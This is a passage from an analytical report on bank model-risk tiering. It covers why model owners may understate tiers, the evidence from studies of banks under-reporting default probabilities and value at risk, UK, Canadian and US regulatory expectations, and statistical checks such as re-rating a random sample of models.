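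When one model produced an alarming number, staff immediately questioned it and demanded an explanation from the people who had built it, but it took months for anyone to find a basic arithmetic error in the other model, which had produced a welcome number. Even if nobody plans a fraud, when staff check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, the errors that remain will tend to be those that make results look better.

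#### How far the case resembles under-tiering

The Senate subcommittee also described a proposal that looks much like splitting. A quantitative analyst in the office suggested dividing the positions between two books in whichever way gave the lowest total capital charge, without changing the contracts in the portfolio. This shows that at least one specialist saw the boundary between books as something to optimise, but it isn't evidence that the bank saved any capital by moving it.

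The motive is similar too. A business unit helped to supply the model and the facts behind a measure that restricted what it could do. Lower reported risk benefited the unit immediately, while the bank's shareholders bore most of the eventual loss. The reviewers faced colleagues who wanted a quick answer.

However, this case involved lowering the measured risk of a portfolio rather than the tier of a model. The office needed the reviewers' approval for its VaR model, so it didn't try to avoid review, and the reviewers approved the model. They could have approved it under the same pressure if the bank had put it in its highest tier. The case is therefore strong evidence that a business line will push for lower measured risk when a risk limit constrains it, but only indirect evidence about tiers. It also shows that a lenient review can benefit a business more than avoiding review, because an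 approved model carries the second line's authority.

Levin instead wanted regulators to promote standardised models, and to consider whether banks should still be allowed to use one set of VaR models for regulatory purposes and another for managing risk or reporting to investors. A bank with several models for the same portfolio has more opportunities to choose the result that suits it. Standard models would reduce those opportunities, but a flaw in the standard would make every bank wrong in the same way.

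### What banks say about their workload

The surveys, in which risk managers describe their burdens, give the best public figures on how much a lower tier saves.

In PwC's sample of 65 institutions, 82% assigned tiers to their models. Of these, 79% used the tier to decide how often to validate a model, and 74% used it to decide how much the validation should cover. A lower tier therefore doesn't change the frequency of validation at about a fifth of the institutions with tiers, or the scope at about a quarter, so model owners there have less to gain from one. PwC recruited respondents, mainly banks and insurers, through its own network. The largest group, 28%, was in South America, and none of those that gave a location was in the United States, so the percentages may not carry over to large American banks.

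RMA's respondents were closer to that population. A quarter validated their highest-risk models every year, half every two years and the rest less often. Just over half validated moderate-risk models every three years and low-risk models every five.

| Tier | Common interval | Validations in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| High | Two years | 5 |
| Moderate | Three years | About 3 |
| Low | Five years | 2 |

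Moving a model from the top tier to the bottom one would therefore save its owner about three validations a decade at a typical bank. If each validation cost $200,000 in fees and delay, the owner would save $600,000, before counting any reduction in scope. The two-year gap at FHFA's office was ordinary by typical banks' standards, even for a high-risk model, so the missing rating was the more serious fault.

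Formal reviews, which are lighter than validations, depend much less on a model's tier than validations do. More than 90% of RMA's respondents reviewed their top-tier models every year, and just over 80% did so for the other tiers. Almost nine in ten had found problems through such reviews, and 68% had at some point followed one with an immediate validation. A model in too low a tier therefore still had a fair chance of being reviewed each year. In 2026, US regulators removed the general expectation of an annual review, which makes the tier matter more.

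RMA also found that banks' models split almost evenly between high, moderate and low risk. A third in the top tier is close to Fannie Mae's share and within the range that Kiritz and colleagues consider useful. The even split may only reflect how banks calibrated their scorecards, so it does not show that they rate their models honestly. An average over 100 banks could also hide several that put hardly any models in the top tier.

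#### Is too much validation the bigger problem?

Risk.net's 2026 benchmarking study of 44 banks points to the opposite problem. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* describes banks' complaints that they spend scarce resources validating models of limited importance, and their worries that their teams can't keep up with internal and regulatory demands. Elsewhere in the study, risk managers reported a growing AI workload with flat resources, and many banks had no documented plan for the failure of a tier 1 model. If the banks' complaint is right, validating minor models takes time that riskier ones need.

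Other surveys support the claim that validators have too much work. In RMA's survey, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more. In PwC's survey, 71% of the institutions that brought in outside help for model risk management said the volume of work exceeded their own capacity. Only 12% of all PwC's respondents considered their model risk function highly robust and advanced.

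The people who gave these answers would gain from lighter rules, because validating fewer minor models would reduce their backlogs and their banks' costs. They may still be short of staff, but they have a reason to prefer less work to requesting a larger budget. In RMA's survey, 69% named cost as the main obstacle to expanding validation, ahead of talent at 56%. A bank with over $250 billion in assets could presumably afford 18 more validators if its managers thought them worth the money. FHFA's examiners also cited limited resources, but the inspector general found that their division hadn't asked for more examiners in its budget requests for 2015 to 2019.

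Banks decide which models are "models of limited importance" largely by their own tiers. If some of those tiers are too low, some of the validations that seem wasted are of important models, and a validator who studies a low-tier model closely may be the first person outside the business to notice. A bank can easily over-validate its low-tier models and understate tiers at the same time. Cutting validation of low-tier models would make understated tiers harder to detect and give model owners more reason to understate them, because a low tier would then spare them more validation.

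Whether validating low-tier models is worthwhile depends on how often the tiers are wrong. Suppose a bank validates 40 low-tier models a year at $50,000 each, or $2 million in total, and each one it finds that belongs in tier 1 saves $400,000 in expected losses. Those savings alone cover the cost if at least five of the 40 are in the wrong tier. If only one or two are, the banks' complaint looks justified, unless the validations also find enough ordinary errors in correctly tiered models. RMA reports that reviews often find problems, but it doesn't break the figure down by tier or count how many reviews moved a model to a higher tier. Banks could supply those numbers from their own records, which would make a much stronger case for lighter validation than a survey of the people who do the work.

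## Statistical studies of risk that banks report themselves

Banks keep their models' tiers private, so outside researchers can't count how many are too low. But banks report default probabilities, trading risk and total assets, and a low figure can reduce the capital they must hold or exempt them from a rule. Researchers can compare these figures with later events, or with other banks' figures for the same borrower. The studies below test whether banks understate risk when doing so benefits them, though none of the studies involves model tiers.

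### German loans under two sets of rules

In 2007 Germany began to let banks set capital for company loans with their own models, under the internal ratings-based approach. A lower estimate of default probability reduced the capital a bank had to hold under these rules, but not under the older standard rules, which gave most company loans a fixed risk weight. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had loans under both sets of rules and estimated default probabilities for both. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this overlap to test whether banks reported lower probabilities for loans under the model-based rules.

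Their data come from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the model-based rules. For those 45 banks, the data from 2008 to 2012 contain about 238,000 yearly observations of loans under the new rules and 59,000 under the old ones.

In 2008 the banks estimated an average default rate of 1.53% for loans under the model-based rules, but 3.05% of these loans defaulted within the next four quarters. For loans under the standard rules, the estimate was 2.65% and the default rate was 2.57%. An unforeseen crisis doesn't explain why the same banks underestimated defaults only on the model-based loans. The estimates for those loans were also too low in every later year of the sample, including during Germany's recovery.

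#### Comparing loans to the same firm

The two groups of loans could still differ in ways that affect the estimates. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan under each set of rules, so that both banks were estimating the same firm's chance of defaulting within a year. The estimates under the model-based rules were 22–29% lower. At the median estimate of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital for an unsecured loan from €5.19 per €100 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

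The average risk weight was 49% for loans under the model-based rules, and the same formula would have given 59% for the other loans. Among loans to the same firm in the same year, the gap was only about 6.5 points, so differences between portfolios seem to explain roughly a third of the 10-point gap. This share is approximate because the second comparison covers fewer firms and adjusts for loan terms.

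Portfolios could matter far more between banks with different kinds of customers. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under the model-based rules into four equal groups by reported default probability.

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100, from reported estimates | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
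| 0.12–0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39–1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Even when capital is based on actual defaults, the riskiest group needs more than twice as much as the safest. The understatement in the same-firm comparison changes required capital by much less, about 12.5–17.5%. Two honest banks with different customers can therefore have very different risk weights, so a ranking of banks by average risk weight is poor evidence of understatement.

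Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised required capital on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The safest group accounts for €24.4 billion of that. The total is probably too high as a measure of deliberate understatement. Sorting loans by the reported estimate puts many honest underestimates in the safest group, so defaults there would exceed the estimates even if banks' errors were random. But random errors should also make the estimates in the riskiest group too high, whereas those were slightly too low.

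#### Did the banks know?

The banks don't seem to have edited their old estimates, since a loan's estimated default probability didn't change significantly when it moved to the model-based rules. But they underestimated defaults more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. The gap between actual and estimated defaults was about 0.8 percentage points larger for the newer loans in 2009 and 1 point larger in 2010. Loans under the standard rules showed no such difference.

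Competition for borrowers could produce this pattern without any dishonesty. Suppose three banks estimate a firm's default probability at 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.8%, and the true figure is 0.6%. Under the model-based rules, the first bank needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the lowest interest rate and win the borrower. Only its estimate then enters the register. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it would affect new loans most, which matches the data.

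Interest rates count against this explanation. A bank that won a loan because it was optimistic about the firm should have charged less, but banks charged the same firms more for loans under the model-based rules. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks were aware of the risk. This is good evidence, but the register doesn't record interest rates, and the researchers could work them out for only 11,759 of nearly 300,000 yearly observations.

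Banks with less capital, which have more incentive to understate risk, also reported lower default probabilities for the same firm. For loans from the best-capitalised banks, with capital ratios above 16.7%, the estimates were higher than actual default rates.

Banks may also have had reason to be cautious about loans still under the standard rules, because supervisors were still deciding whether to approve the models for those loans. In 2010 the average estimate for these loans was 2.64%, against an actual default rate of 1.73%. So some of the gap between the two groups could come from caution about these loans, as well as optimism about the others. But caution doesn't explain why the model-based estimates were below actual defaults. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and their evidence fits a bank that leaves awkward facts out of its estimates better than one that falsifies them.

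### Different banks' estimates for the same loan

US regulators collect banks' risk estimates for large loans that several banks share. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these data to compare the default probabilities that 15 banks estimated for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter, so differences in the banks' borrowers can't explain the gaps.

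One bank's estimates of default probability were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's core capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default probabilities were about 0.07 percentage points lower relative to the median, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference between banks with low and high capital was as large as one percentage point.

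Such differences can save a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos calculate that, for an average loan, reducing the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the risk weight from 90% to 75%. With an 8% capital requirement, a bank then needs $6 million of capital for a $100 million loan instead of $7.2 million.

The link between capital and low estimates was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, which outsiders know more about. This matches the prediction that model owners will skew the answers that are hardest to verify.

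#### Other reasons for low estimates

Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself over time. Lasting differences in banks' willingness to take risks therefore can't explain it. Reverse causation is also unlikely, because low estimates on their own would raise a bank's capital ratio.

Another possible explanation is that banks with little capital join only the loans they are optimistic about. The bank that arranges a loan is less free to be selective, because it earns fees and wants to keep the borrower as a customer. The link was stronger among arranging banks with newly made loans than in the full sample, so selectiveness probably doesn't explain all of it.

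However, Plosser and Santos didn't compare the estimates with actual defaults. Their results show that banks with little capital reported lower risk than others, but not whose estimates were right. On average only 2.4 banks reported on each loan, so the median was often the midpoint between two estimates. In those cases, if one bank was too cautious, the other looked too optimistic. Some banks were also still in a trial period in which their estimates didn't yet determine their capital requirements. They had reason to develop a favourable model, but it wouldn't lower those requirements until the trial ended.

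Loan prices provide a partial check on the risk estimates that banks report. The published version of *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that estimates from banks with little capital were worse at explaining the prices those banks charged for loans. This suggests that these banks left some of what they knew about their borrowers out of the estimates they reported.

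In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine US banks differed widely in the default probabilities they assigned to shared loans. Only a few of the banks were systematically high or low, so much of the disagreement may be honest rather than a sign of bias.

### Trading losses above the reported limit

Banks also use their own models to report value at risk (VaR), the measure that JPMorgan's faulty spreadsheet halved. At 99% confidence, a bank's trading loss should exceed its reported VaR on one day in 100, or about 0.63 times in a quarter with 63 trading days. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted these breaches at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. Its main sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter.

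Counting breaches distinguishes a bank that understates its risk from one that simply takes more risk. If a bank doubles its positions, its VaR should double too, and losses should still exceed it on one day in 100. But if the true VaR is $100 million and the bank reports $80 million, it will have about two breaches a quarter instead of 0.63, assuming its daily results follow a normal distribution.

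When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter. The average was 0.54 breaches per quarter. Begley and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, this corresponds to understating VaR by roughly 20%.

#### Understatement or bad luck

The financial crisis is the obvious alternative explanation. The average bank had 0.09 breaches a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. Begley and colleagues adjust for shocks that affected all banks in a quarter and for any lasting weakness in a particular bank's models, but these adjustments don't remove the effect of shocks that hit some banks harder than others. A bank with many mortgage securities could lose capital in one quarter and suffer further unexpected losses in the next, even if no one had tried to understate its risk.

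Begley and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out. The result held when they adjusted for exposure to mortgage securities and when they excluded 2007, a year in which banks' models may still have lagged behind the market.

They also used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no special scrutiny, but at the fifth its supervisor examines the model and raises the bank's capital requirement. A bank that already has four breaches after three quarters will probably reach a fifth anyway, so it has less to lose from another breach. Banks with four to eight breaches over three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those with three or fewer.

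That difference is large, but the first group has only 24 observations. Past breaches could also predict new ones simply because the same market turmoil continued. Begley and colleagues reply that a model's quality is unlikely to change suddenly at exactly that threshold, and they found no meaningful effect when they moved the threshold.

The study's most serious problem is that its main result depends on the crisis. When the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009 was excluded and the adjustments for bank and quarter were kept, the effect of capital was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is consistent with banks understating risk only when capital is scarce, since they gain most from understatement then, but it would also be expected if uneven shocks had caused the breaches. The study makes understatement in a crisis plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the German comparison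 of loans to the same firm.

### Staying below an asset threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on US banks with more than $10 billion in assets. These include supervision by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and limits on debit-card fees, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank critical of such cut-offs. The burden jumps at the threshold, much as it does between model tiers.

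Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the bunching of banks just below Dodd-Frank's size thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. According to Columbia Business School, they analysed 19 years of bank reports from before and after the law, looking at the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. Comparing the two periods helps rule out that banks had always tended to stop at these sizes for some other reason.

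The method estimates the cost of regulation from the profit banks give up to avoid it. Suppose a bank could earn $5 million more a year by growing from $9.9 billion to $10.4 billion in assets. If it chooses not to grow, it presumably expects the extra rules to cost at least that much. Alvero and colleagues found that the costs were substantial but significantly lower than banks had claimed, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which banks describe the burden of validation.

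Bunching of this kind can happen without false reporting. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. A bank that stays at $9.9 billion by lending less really is smaller. Similarly, a model owner can get a low tier without misreporting anything by actually limiting the model's use.

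The International Center for Law & Economics says banks also respond by restructuring or by growing through mergers. It notes that asset size is only a rough measure of risk, as the bank failures of 2023 showed. A tiering tool that relies heavily on exposure has the same weakness, even if every owner reports exposure honestly.

### What carries over to model tiers

In the German, shared-loan and trading studies, banks estimated their own risk, gained if the estimates were low, and knew that supervisors would find the estimates hard to check. A model owner filling in a tiering questionnaire is in much the same position. When the measure was total assets, which are easier to verify, banks seem to have changed their actual size instead of misreporting it.

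Supervisors also had trouble seeing a pattern across many reports because they assessed the German banks' models one at a time, often with too little data on each to detect a bias. Behn and colleagues could pool all the loans. When the European Central Bank later reviewed internal models at the banks it supervised, it planned more than 200 on-site examinations and used about 100 staff. A bank's second line also has trouble seeing a pattern if it checks each model's answers separately.

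#### A smaller stake

The payoff condition depends on how much an owner saves, and banks usually save much more by lowering their capital requirements than model owners save by lowering a tier. The German estimate of €34.7 billion averages about €770 million for each of the 45 banks. If shareholders' money costs a bank five percentage points a year more than debt, each bank saves almost €39 million a year. Escaping one validation might save a model's owner $200,000, as in the earlier example. Banks will therefore put far more effort into lowering their capital requirements than owners will into lowering a tier.

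The saving on a single loan can be small, though. For a €10 million unsecured loan, lowering the estimated default probability from 0.49% to 0.38% saves about €66,000 of capital, which is worth €3,300 a year at the same cost of capital. These savings add up over thousands of loans, so the bank's managers have reason to welcome a model or habit that lowers all the estimates. The benefits of low tiers don't add up in the same way for a model owner who has only a few models.

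#### Who gains

The whole bank gains from lower capital requirements, at least until losses arrive. Its senior managers and its risk function may both want low risk estimates, and the main opponent is an outside supervisor. When a business line understates a model's risk tier, it saves the cost of validation while the rest of the bank shares the risk, so senior managers have a reason to want the tier corrected. Understatement should therefore be less common in tiering than in capital estimates.

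The contrast is only partial. Plosser and Santos point out that banks also divide capital among their departments, so a single business line can gain from a low risk estimate too. An overworked second line may also prefer low tiers. Supervisors had to approve the German banks' capital models before use, but a bank usually decides its own tiers. The motive to understate tiers is therefore weaker, but so is the outside check, and the studies don't show which difference matters more.

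#### No outcome to compare

A bank can test its default probabilities against thousands of loans, and its VaR against each trading day's profit or loss. It has no such test for its tiers, because most models don't fail badly in any given year. Suppose a bank has 20 models in tier 3 that belong in tier 1, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. It should expect one such failure every two and a half years. Until the first one, its records will look the same as those of a bank whose tiers are right.

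A large loss from a tier 3 model would suggest that someone had understated the model's importance, but the absence of losses shows very little about whether the tier was right. The methods in Behn et al. and Begley et al. rely on later defaults and losses, so they are hard to apply to tiers.

Plosser and Santos's method is easier to adapt because it compares two estimates and doesn't need data on outcomes. But a borrower's default probability should be the same at every bank, whereas a model's tier depends on how each bank uses it. Two banks could buy the same credit model, one for its main mortgage business and the other for a small pilot, and correctly put it in different tiers. A fair comparison would need two people to rate the same model for the same uses in the same bank.

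## How disputes are settled and misclassification is found

Whenever the second line disputes a model owner's answers, the bank informally compares two ratings of the same model. It can also do this deliberately by re-rating models that nobody has complained about.

### From the questionnaire to the committee

Suppose the mortgage default model is in tier 2, with 60 points on the simplified scorecard, and its owner has declared no regulatory use. A second-line reviewer then learns that the team that calculates the bank's loss allowance receives the model's default probabilities every month. If that counts as a regulatory use, the model moves to tier 1.

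The owner replies that the allowance team uses the figures only to cross-check its own. The reviewer can check this by asking the team and looking at its calculations. Even if it is true, the bank still has to decide whether a cross-check counts as a regulatory use. If the bank's policy doesn't cover this, the bank should add its decision to the policy so that the next owner gets the same answer.

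At most firms the head of model risk management decides disputes over a model's tier, and the owner can escalate. For a new scorecard, Kiritz and colleagues advise the model risk group to resolve problems with individual tiers by talking with owners and business leads. Firms that have never had tiers usually invite comments on the overall results and avoid bargaining over each weight. That seems wise, because changing a weight affects every model. If the owner got the weight for regulatory use cut from 20 points to 15, the mortgage model would score 75 and stay in tier 2, and similar models that nobody had discussed would stay there too.

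OSFI, the Canadian regulator, describes the formal steps. A model may start with a temporary rating, which an independent reviewer can confirm or challenge. An approver then affirms the rating when deciding whether the bank may use the model. The approver can be one person but often belongs to a senior body such as a model risk committee.

Under OSFI's guideline, the rating also helps determine how senior the approver must be. If the mortgage model enters the process in tier 2, a junior approver may affirm that tier, and the committee that hears tier 1 cases never sees the model. A bank can prevent this by sending every disputed model to the approver for the higher-risk of the two tiers.

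The bank also needs a rule for which tier applies until the dispute is decided, since the UK and Canadian regulators leave the timetable to each bank. If the owner's tier applies, a nine-month dispute delays the full validation by nine months, which benefits the owner even if the reviewer wins. If the reviewer's tier applies, the owner has a reason to produce evidence quickly.

### Who may change a rating

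A fair appeals process can leave a bank with under-tiered models even if nobody lies, because owners appeal when they think a tier is too high, but hardly anyone appeals because a tier is too low. Suppose everyone is honest and a tool puts 80 of 100 models in the right tier, rates ten too high and rates ten too low. The owners of the overrated models appeal and win. The bank now has 90 models in the right tier, and the other ten are all rated too low.

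Some banks let the head of model risk management raise a tier but not lower it. This partly corrects the imbalance and protects the head from pressure, because owners gain nothing by lobbying someone who can't lower their tier. But if the tool overrates a model, the owner can get a lower tier only by changing an answer on the questionnaire. An owner who can't get an exception may understate the number of users, which is harder to spot than an override because an override leaves a record.

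| Who may override the tool | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The head, in either direction | Corrects the tool's errors quickly | The business can press the head for lower tiers |
| The head, but only upwards | Removes that pressure | Owners may change their answers instead |
| The head upwards, a committee downwards | Puts reasons for a lower tier on record | Committee members may own models themselves |

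Splitting the power between the head and a committee looks best, provided that business lines don't dominate the committee. The head of mortgages might hesitate to oppose a lower tier for the trading desk's model if the committee will consider her own model next month.

### What regulators expect

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks to assign tiers by rating each model's materiality and complexity. Materiality covers the model's size and purpose, including its possible effect on the bank's solvency, while complexity covers factors such as data quality, method and frequency of use. The PRA also expects the tier to reflect the extra uncertainty from some weaknesses in development, such as using data that don't represent the bank's customers.

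The PRA expects validators or another informed party to review a bank's tiering method periodically. It also expects validators, whenever they examine a model, to independently reassess its tier and the accuracy of the information behind it. Both checks are necessary because even a sound scorecard gives the wrong tier if a model's owner supplies a false answer. But validators return to low-tier models least often. At the interval common in RMA's survey, a false answer could go uncorrected for five years.

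A UK bank's policy should also cover who assesses materiality and complexity, how often the bank repeats the tiering, and how it approves the result. The PRA doesn't name an approver for individual tiers, but it expects one senior manager to be accountable for the whole framework, so supervisors know whom to question if approvals turn out to be lax.

These expectations took effect on 17 May 2024, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which amended them in April 2026. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) explains that firms don't have to meet them to get permission to use internal capital models, and have 12 months to comply after first receiving it. Firms with permission now also use these principles, instead of an older, separate set, to assess how they manage stress-testing models.

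Canada's regulator, OSFI, expects ratings to reflect factors such as the portfolio's size and growth, the model's purpose and autonomy, the reliability of its data, and its effects on customers. Banks should review ratings regularly and after trigger events, such as a fall in performance or a material change in the model's use, data or infrastructure. OSFI says a review "may" include a challenge to the rating, whereas the PRA expects UK validators always to reassess it. OSFI is more specific than the PRA about approval, saying that the approver typically affirms the rating along with the model.

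OSFI's new guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI had proposed giving institutions 12 months to prepare, but they asked for three years, and it gave them almost 20 months. Until then the older guideline applies, and it covers only deposit-taking institutions, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The new one also covers insurers.

FHFA, the US housing-finance regulator, addressed tiering before the bank regulators did. *AB 2013-07* (2013) says each company's policies should include clear guidelines for ranking models, generally by complexity, business impact and extent of use. The board or its delegate has the final say on what counts as a model, so a model's owner can't settle that question alone.

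FHFA's *Supplemental Guidance to Advisory Bulletin 2013-07* (2022) makes it harder to pass off a model as a calculator. Under the guidance, a company should treat a significant calculator or spreadsheet as a model if, for example, it supplies inputs to a model, uses a model's outputs, makes assumptions, or uses quantitative methods. The mortgage lookup table built from a regression would easily qualify. FHFA also says that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, so even a competent reviewer won't win many disputes without influence.

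It is less certain that FHFA's guidance still applies in full. By late 2026 there was no clear sign that the agency had withdrawn either bulletin, but it doesn't always announce such changes. Hollier (2025), in *FHFA Rescinds Numerous Biden-Era Policies*, reported that the agency had rescinded, deleted or closed at least eight directives without posting a notice on its website. The 2013 bulletin also takes its definition of a model from the bank guidance that other US regulators replaced in April 2026.

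| | Main criteria | Reassessment of a tier | Approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Materiality and complexity | Independent, at each validation | Process set by bank policy | In force, amended April 2026 |
| Canada | Quantitative and qualitative factors | Regular and after trigger events; reviewers may challenge it | Approver affirms the rating | Applies from May 2027 |
| US housing finance | Complexity, impact and extent of use | Set by company policy | Board or delegate decides what is a model | No withdrawal found, but uncertain |
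| US banks | Exposure and purpose, with inherent risk | Left to the bank | Left to the bank | In force since April 2026, not binding |

### Testing the owner's answers

None of these regulators prescribes a full set of tests for catching false answers. Each check in the next table addresses a particular way to lower a rating, but it is unclear how many banks use these checks.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
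|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with logs, ledgers and reports | Understated exposure or users, missing uses, "retired" models still running | Figures that staff pass on by email or in conversation |
| Searching for shared code, data or owners | Splitting and copies | Rewritten code, unless the bank compares outputs |
| Looking for scores just below a cut-off | Shaded answers | A large false answer that takes the score far below |
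| Automatic triggers | Growth and endless pilots | Growth spread over several records |
| Attestation | Little by itself, but it makes ignorance harder to claim | Anything the signer doesn't know |
| Blind re-rating | Most errors in listed models | Tools missing from the inventory |

#### Logs, ledgers and reports

The bank's ledgers can show that the mortgage model covers $12 billion of loans when its owner declared $3 billion. Access records can show that 200 loan officers open its results when the owner declared two users. A list of scheduled data transfers may show a file going to the loss-allowance system every month. These records are useful because other people create them for other purposes, and the model's owner usually can't change them.

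Logs can show that someone opened a file but not whether they relied on it, and they record nothing if an analyst reads a number aloud in a meeting. The second line can fill some of these gaps by taking an important figure from the board's risk report or a regulatory filing, asking the people who produced it where it came from, and following the calculation back to its source. This can uncover a use that the owner left out or a tool that nobody listed as a model.

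The PRA expects banks to monitor whether staff have used a model beyond its intended purpose. It also makes users accountable for keeping to that purpose. A reviewer can therefore ask the users, as well as the owner, how a model is used.

#### Shared code, data and owners

The second line can find a split model only by comparing records with each other. An inventory of 600 models contains 179,700 pairs, too many to read through. If 60 owners have ten models each, comparing only models with the same owner reduces this to 2,700 pairs, which software can screen for identical code or data. OSFI's new guideline requires banks to record the owner and developer of every model they identify, even those with negligible risk. It doesn't require them to record data sources for the negligible ones, so a search by data could miss a model split into pieces small enough to be rated negligible.

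An owner can defeat a search for identical code by rewriting the code. A better test is to feed the same 1,000 invented borrowers into each model. If three "regional" models predict the same default probability for every borrower, they are the same formula, however different their code looks. Reviewers should then add up the models' exposures and rate them as a group.

Sharing code or data isn't suspicious on its own. Hundreds of models may use the same software library or house-price data for good reasons, and competent developers reuse code that works.

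#### Scores just below a cut-off

Suppose 31 models score from 75 to just under 80 and only four score from 80 to just under 85. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side of the cut-off of 80, 31 or more would fall below it by chance about two times in a million. The test is much weaker in a small bank. With six models near the cut-off, five or more would fall below it by chance about 11% of the time.

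The equal-odds assumption may also be wrong. On the simplified scorecard, exposure is scored in steps of ten points and regulatory use adds either 0 or 20 points, so scores cluster at certain totals even when the answers are honest. Before accusing anyone, the second line should check which totals are common among models whose answers it has verified.

Reviewers can often learn more from how an owner's answers changed than from the final scores. Owners who asked for an indicative tier may know their score before they submit their final answers. If an owner sees a score of 81, lowers the number of users by one grade on the published scorecard and resubmits at 79.75, the reviewer should ask what changed. Reviewers can only spot such changes if the bank keeps every version of the questionnaire.

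A bank could instead keep the scorecard's weights secret. Kiritz and colleagues favour transparency, because owners who understand the tool can plan their documentation and are more likely to accept the result. They don't discuss the risk that an owner who knows the weights also knows which answer to misstate to get a lower tier. Saving old answers still seems a better remedy than secrecy, since owners who fill in the questionnaire every year would probably work out which questions matter most anyway.

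#### Triggers and attestation

In the earlier growth example, the loans covered by a model grew 60% a year from $0.9 billion, and the bank didn't move the model to tier 2 until year 6. An automatic alert at $5 billion would have gone off after about three years and eight months. An alert at $4 billion would have given the bank almost six months to prepare for the higher tier. To prevent splitting, the alert should use the total across all records that share a formula. A pilot should also have an alert on its end date, because a low-volume pilot can run for years without reaching a size limit.

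Attestation is the weakest check on the facts, but it helps establish intent. An owner who signs "this model is not material" can later say that the word was unclear, but would find it much harder to explain signing "no regulatory report in the past quarter used this model's output" if one did. The bank can also ask users to sign a list of the models they rely on. If the allowance team lists the mortgage model but the model's owner doesn't list that team as a user, the reviewer has found a missing use without accusing anyone of lying.

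### Re-rating a random sample

The checks described so far look for particular kinds of error. To estimate how many models are in the wrong tier overall, a bank has to re-rate models chosen at random, including those that look fine.

Suppose a bank has 600 low-tier models. It picks 60 at random, re-rates them and finds that three belong in a higher tier. The best estimate of the error rate is 3/60, or 5%, which would mean 30 wrong tiers among the 600. But chance could easily have put one wrong model in the sample, or six. The standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 1% to 14%. If the true rate were below 1%, finding three or more errors in 60 would be very unlikely, and if it were above 14%, finding three or fewer would be. The bank could therefore have as few as six wrong tiers or as many as 84. (The exact range is slightly narrower,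 because the bank has already examined a tenth of the models.)

Re-rating 240 models and finding 12 wrong would also give 5%, but with an interval of about 3% to 9%. Roughly halving the uncertainty takes four times as much work. A bank could spread that work over four years if the error rate stays about the same.

#### When the sample finds nothing

Finding no errors in a random sample of 60 tiers doesn't show that all 600 are right. If 30 of the 600 were wrong, the sample would still have about a 4% chance of missing all of them. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n checks with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 3/60, or 5%.

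If 30 tiers are wrong and correcting each one would save an expected $400,000, the bank could be missing $12 million of savings even though the re-ratings found no errors. Ruling out a 1% error rate with the same confidence would take about 235 re-ratings without an error.

#### Why the sample must include low tiers

A check of tier 1 can find only models that the bank has rated too high, though some banks might prefer to re-rate only that tier on the grounds that its models matter most. Suppose the bank also has 100 models in tier 1, re-rates them all and finds that every one belongs there. It still won't have found any of the 30 misplaced models, because they are all in lower tiers.

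For the same reason, a sample from the inventory can't include tools that nobody has listed. To find those, the bank needs to sample from another list, such as its scheduled computer jobs or the figures in its regulatory reports. OSFI also expects institutions to survey their staff periodically to identify new models.

#### Making the second rating independent

A re-rater who works from the owner's questionnaire would repeat every false answer in it, so the facts have to come from ledgers, logs and users. The re-rater also shouldn't know each model's current tier. If all 60 models came from the lowest tier, the re-rater would guess that, so the bank should mix in some models from higher tiers.

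These extra models also help because a model in the lowest tier can't move down, so even honest disagreement about its tier will look like under-tiering. If two careful people would disagree about 3% of such models, a sample of 60 would produce about two upward moves even if every answer were true. The bank should therefore report the number of tiers that changed because someone found a new fact, such as a missing use, separately from the number that changed because the re-rater weighed the same facts differently.

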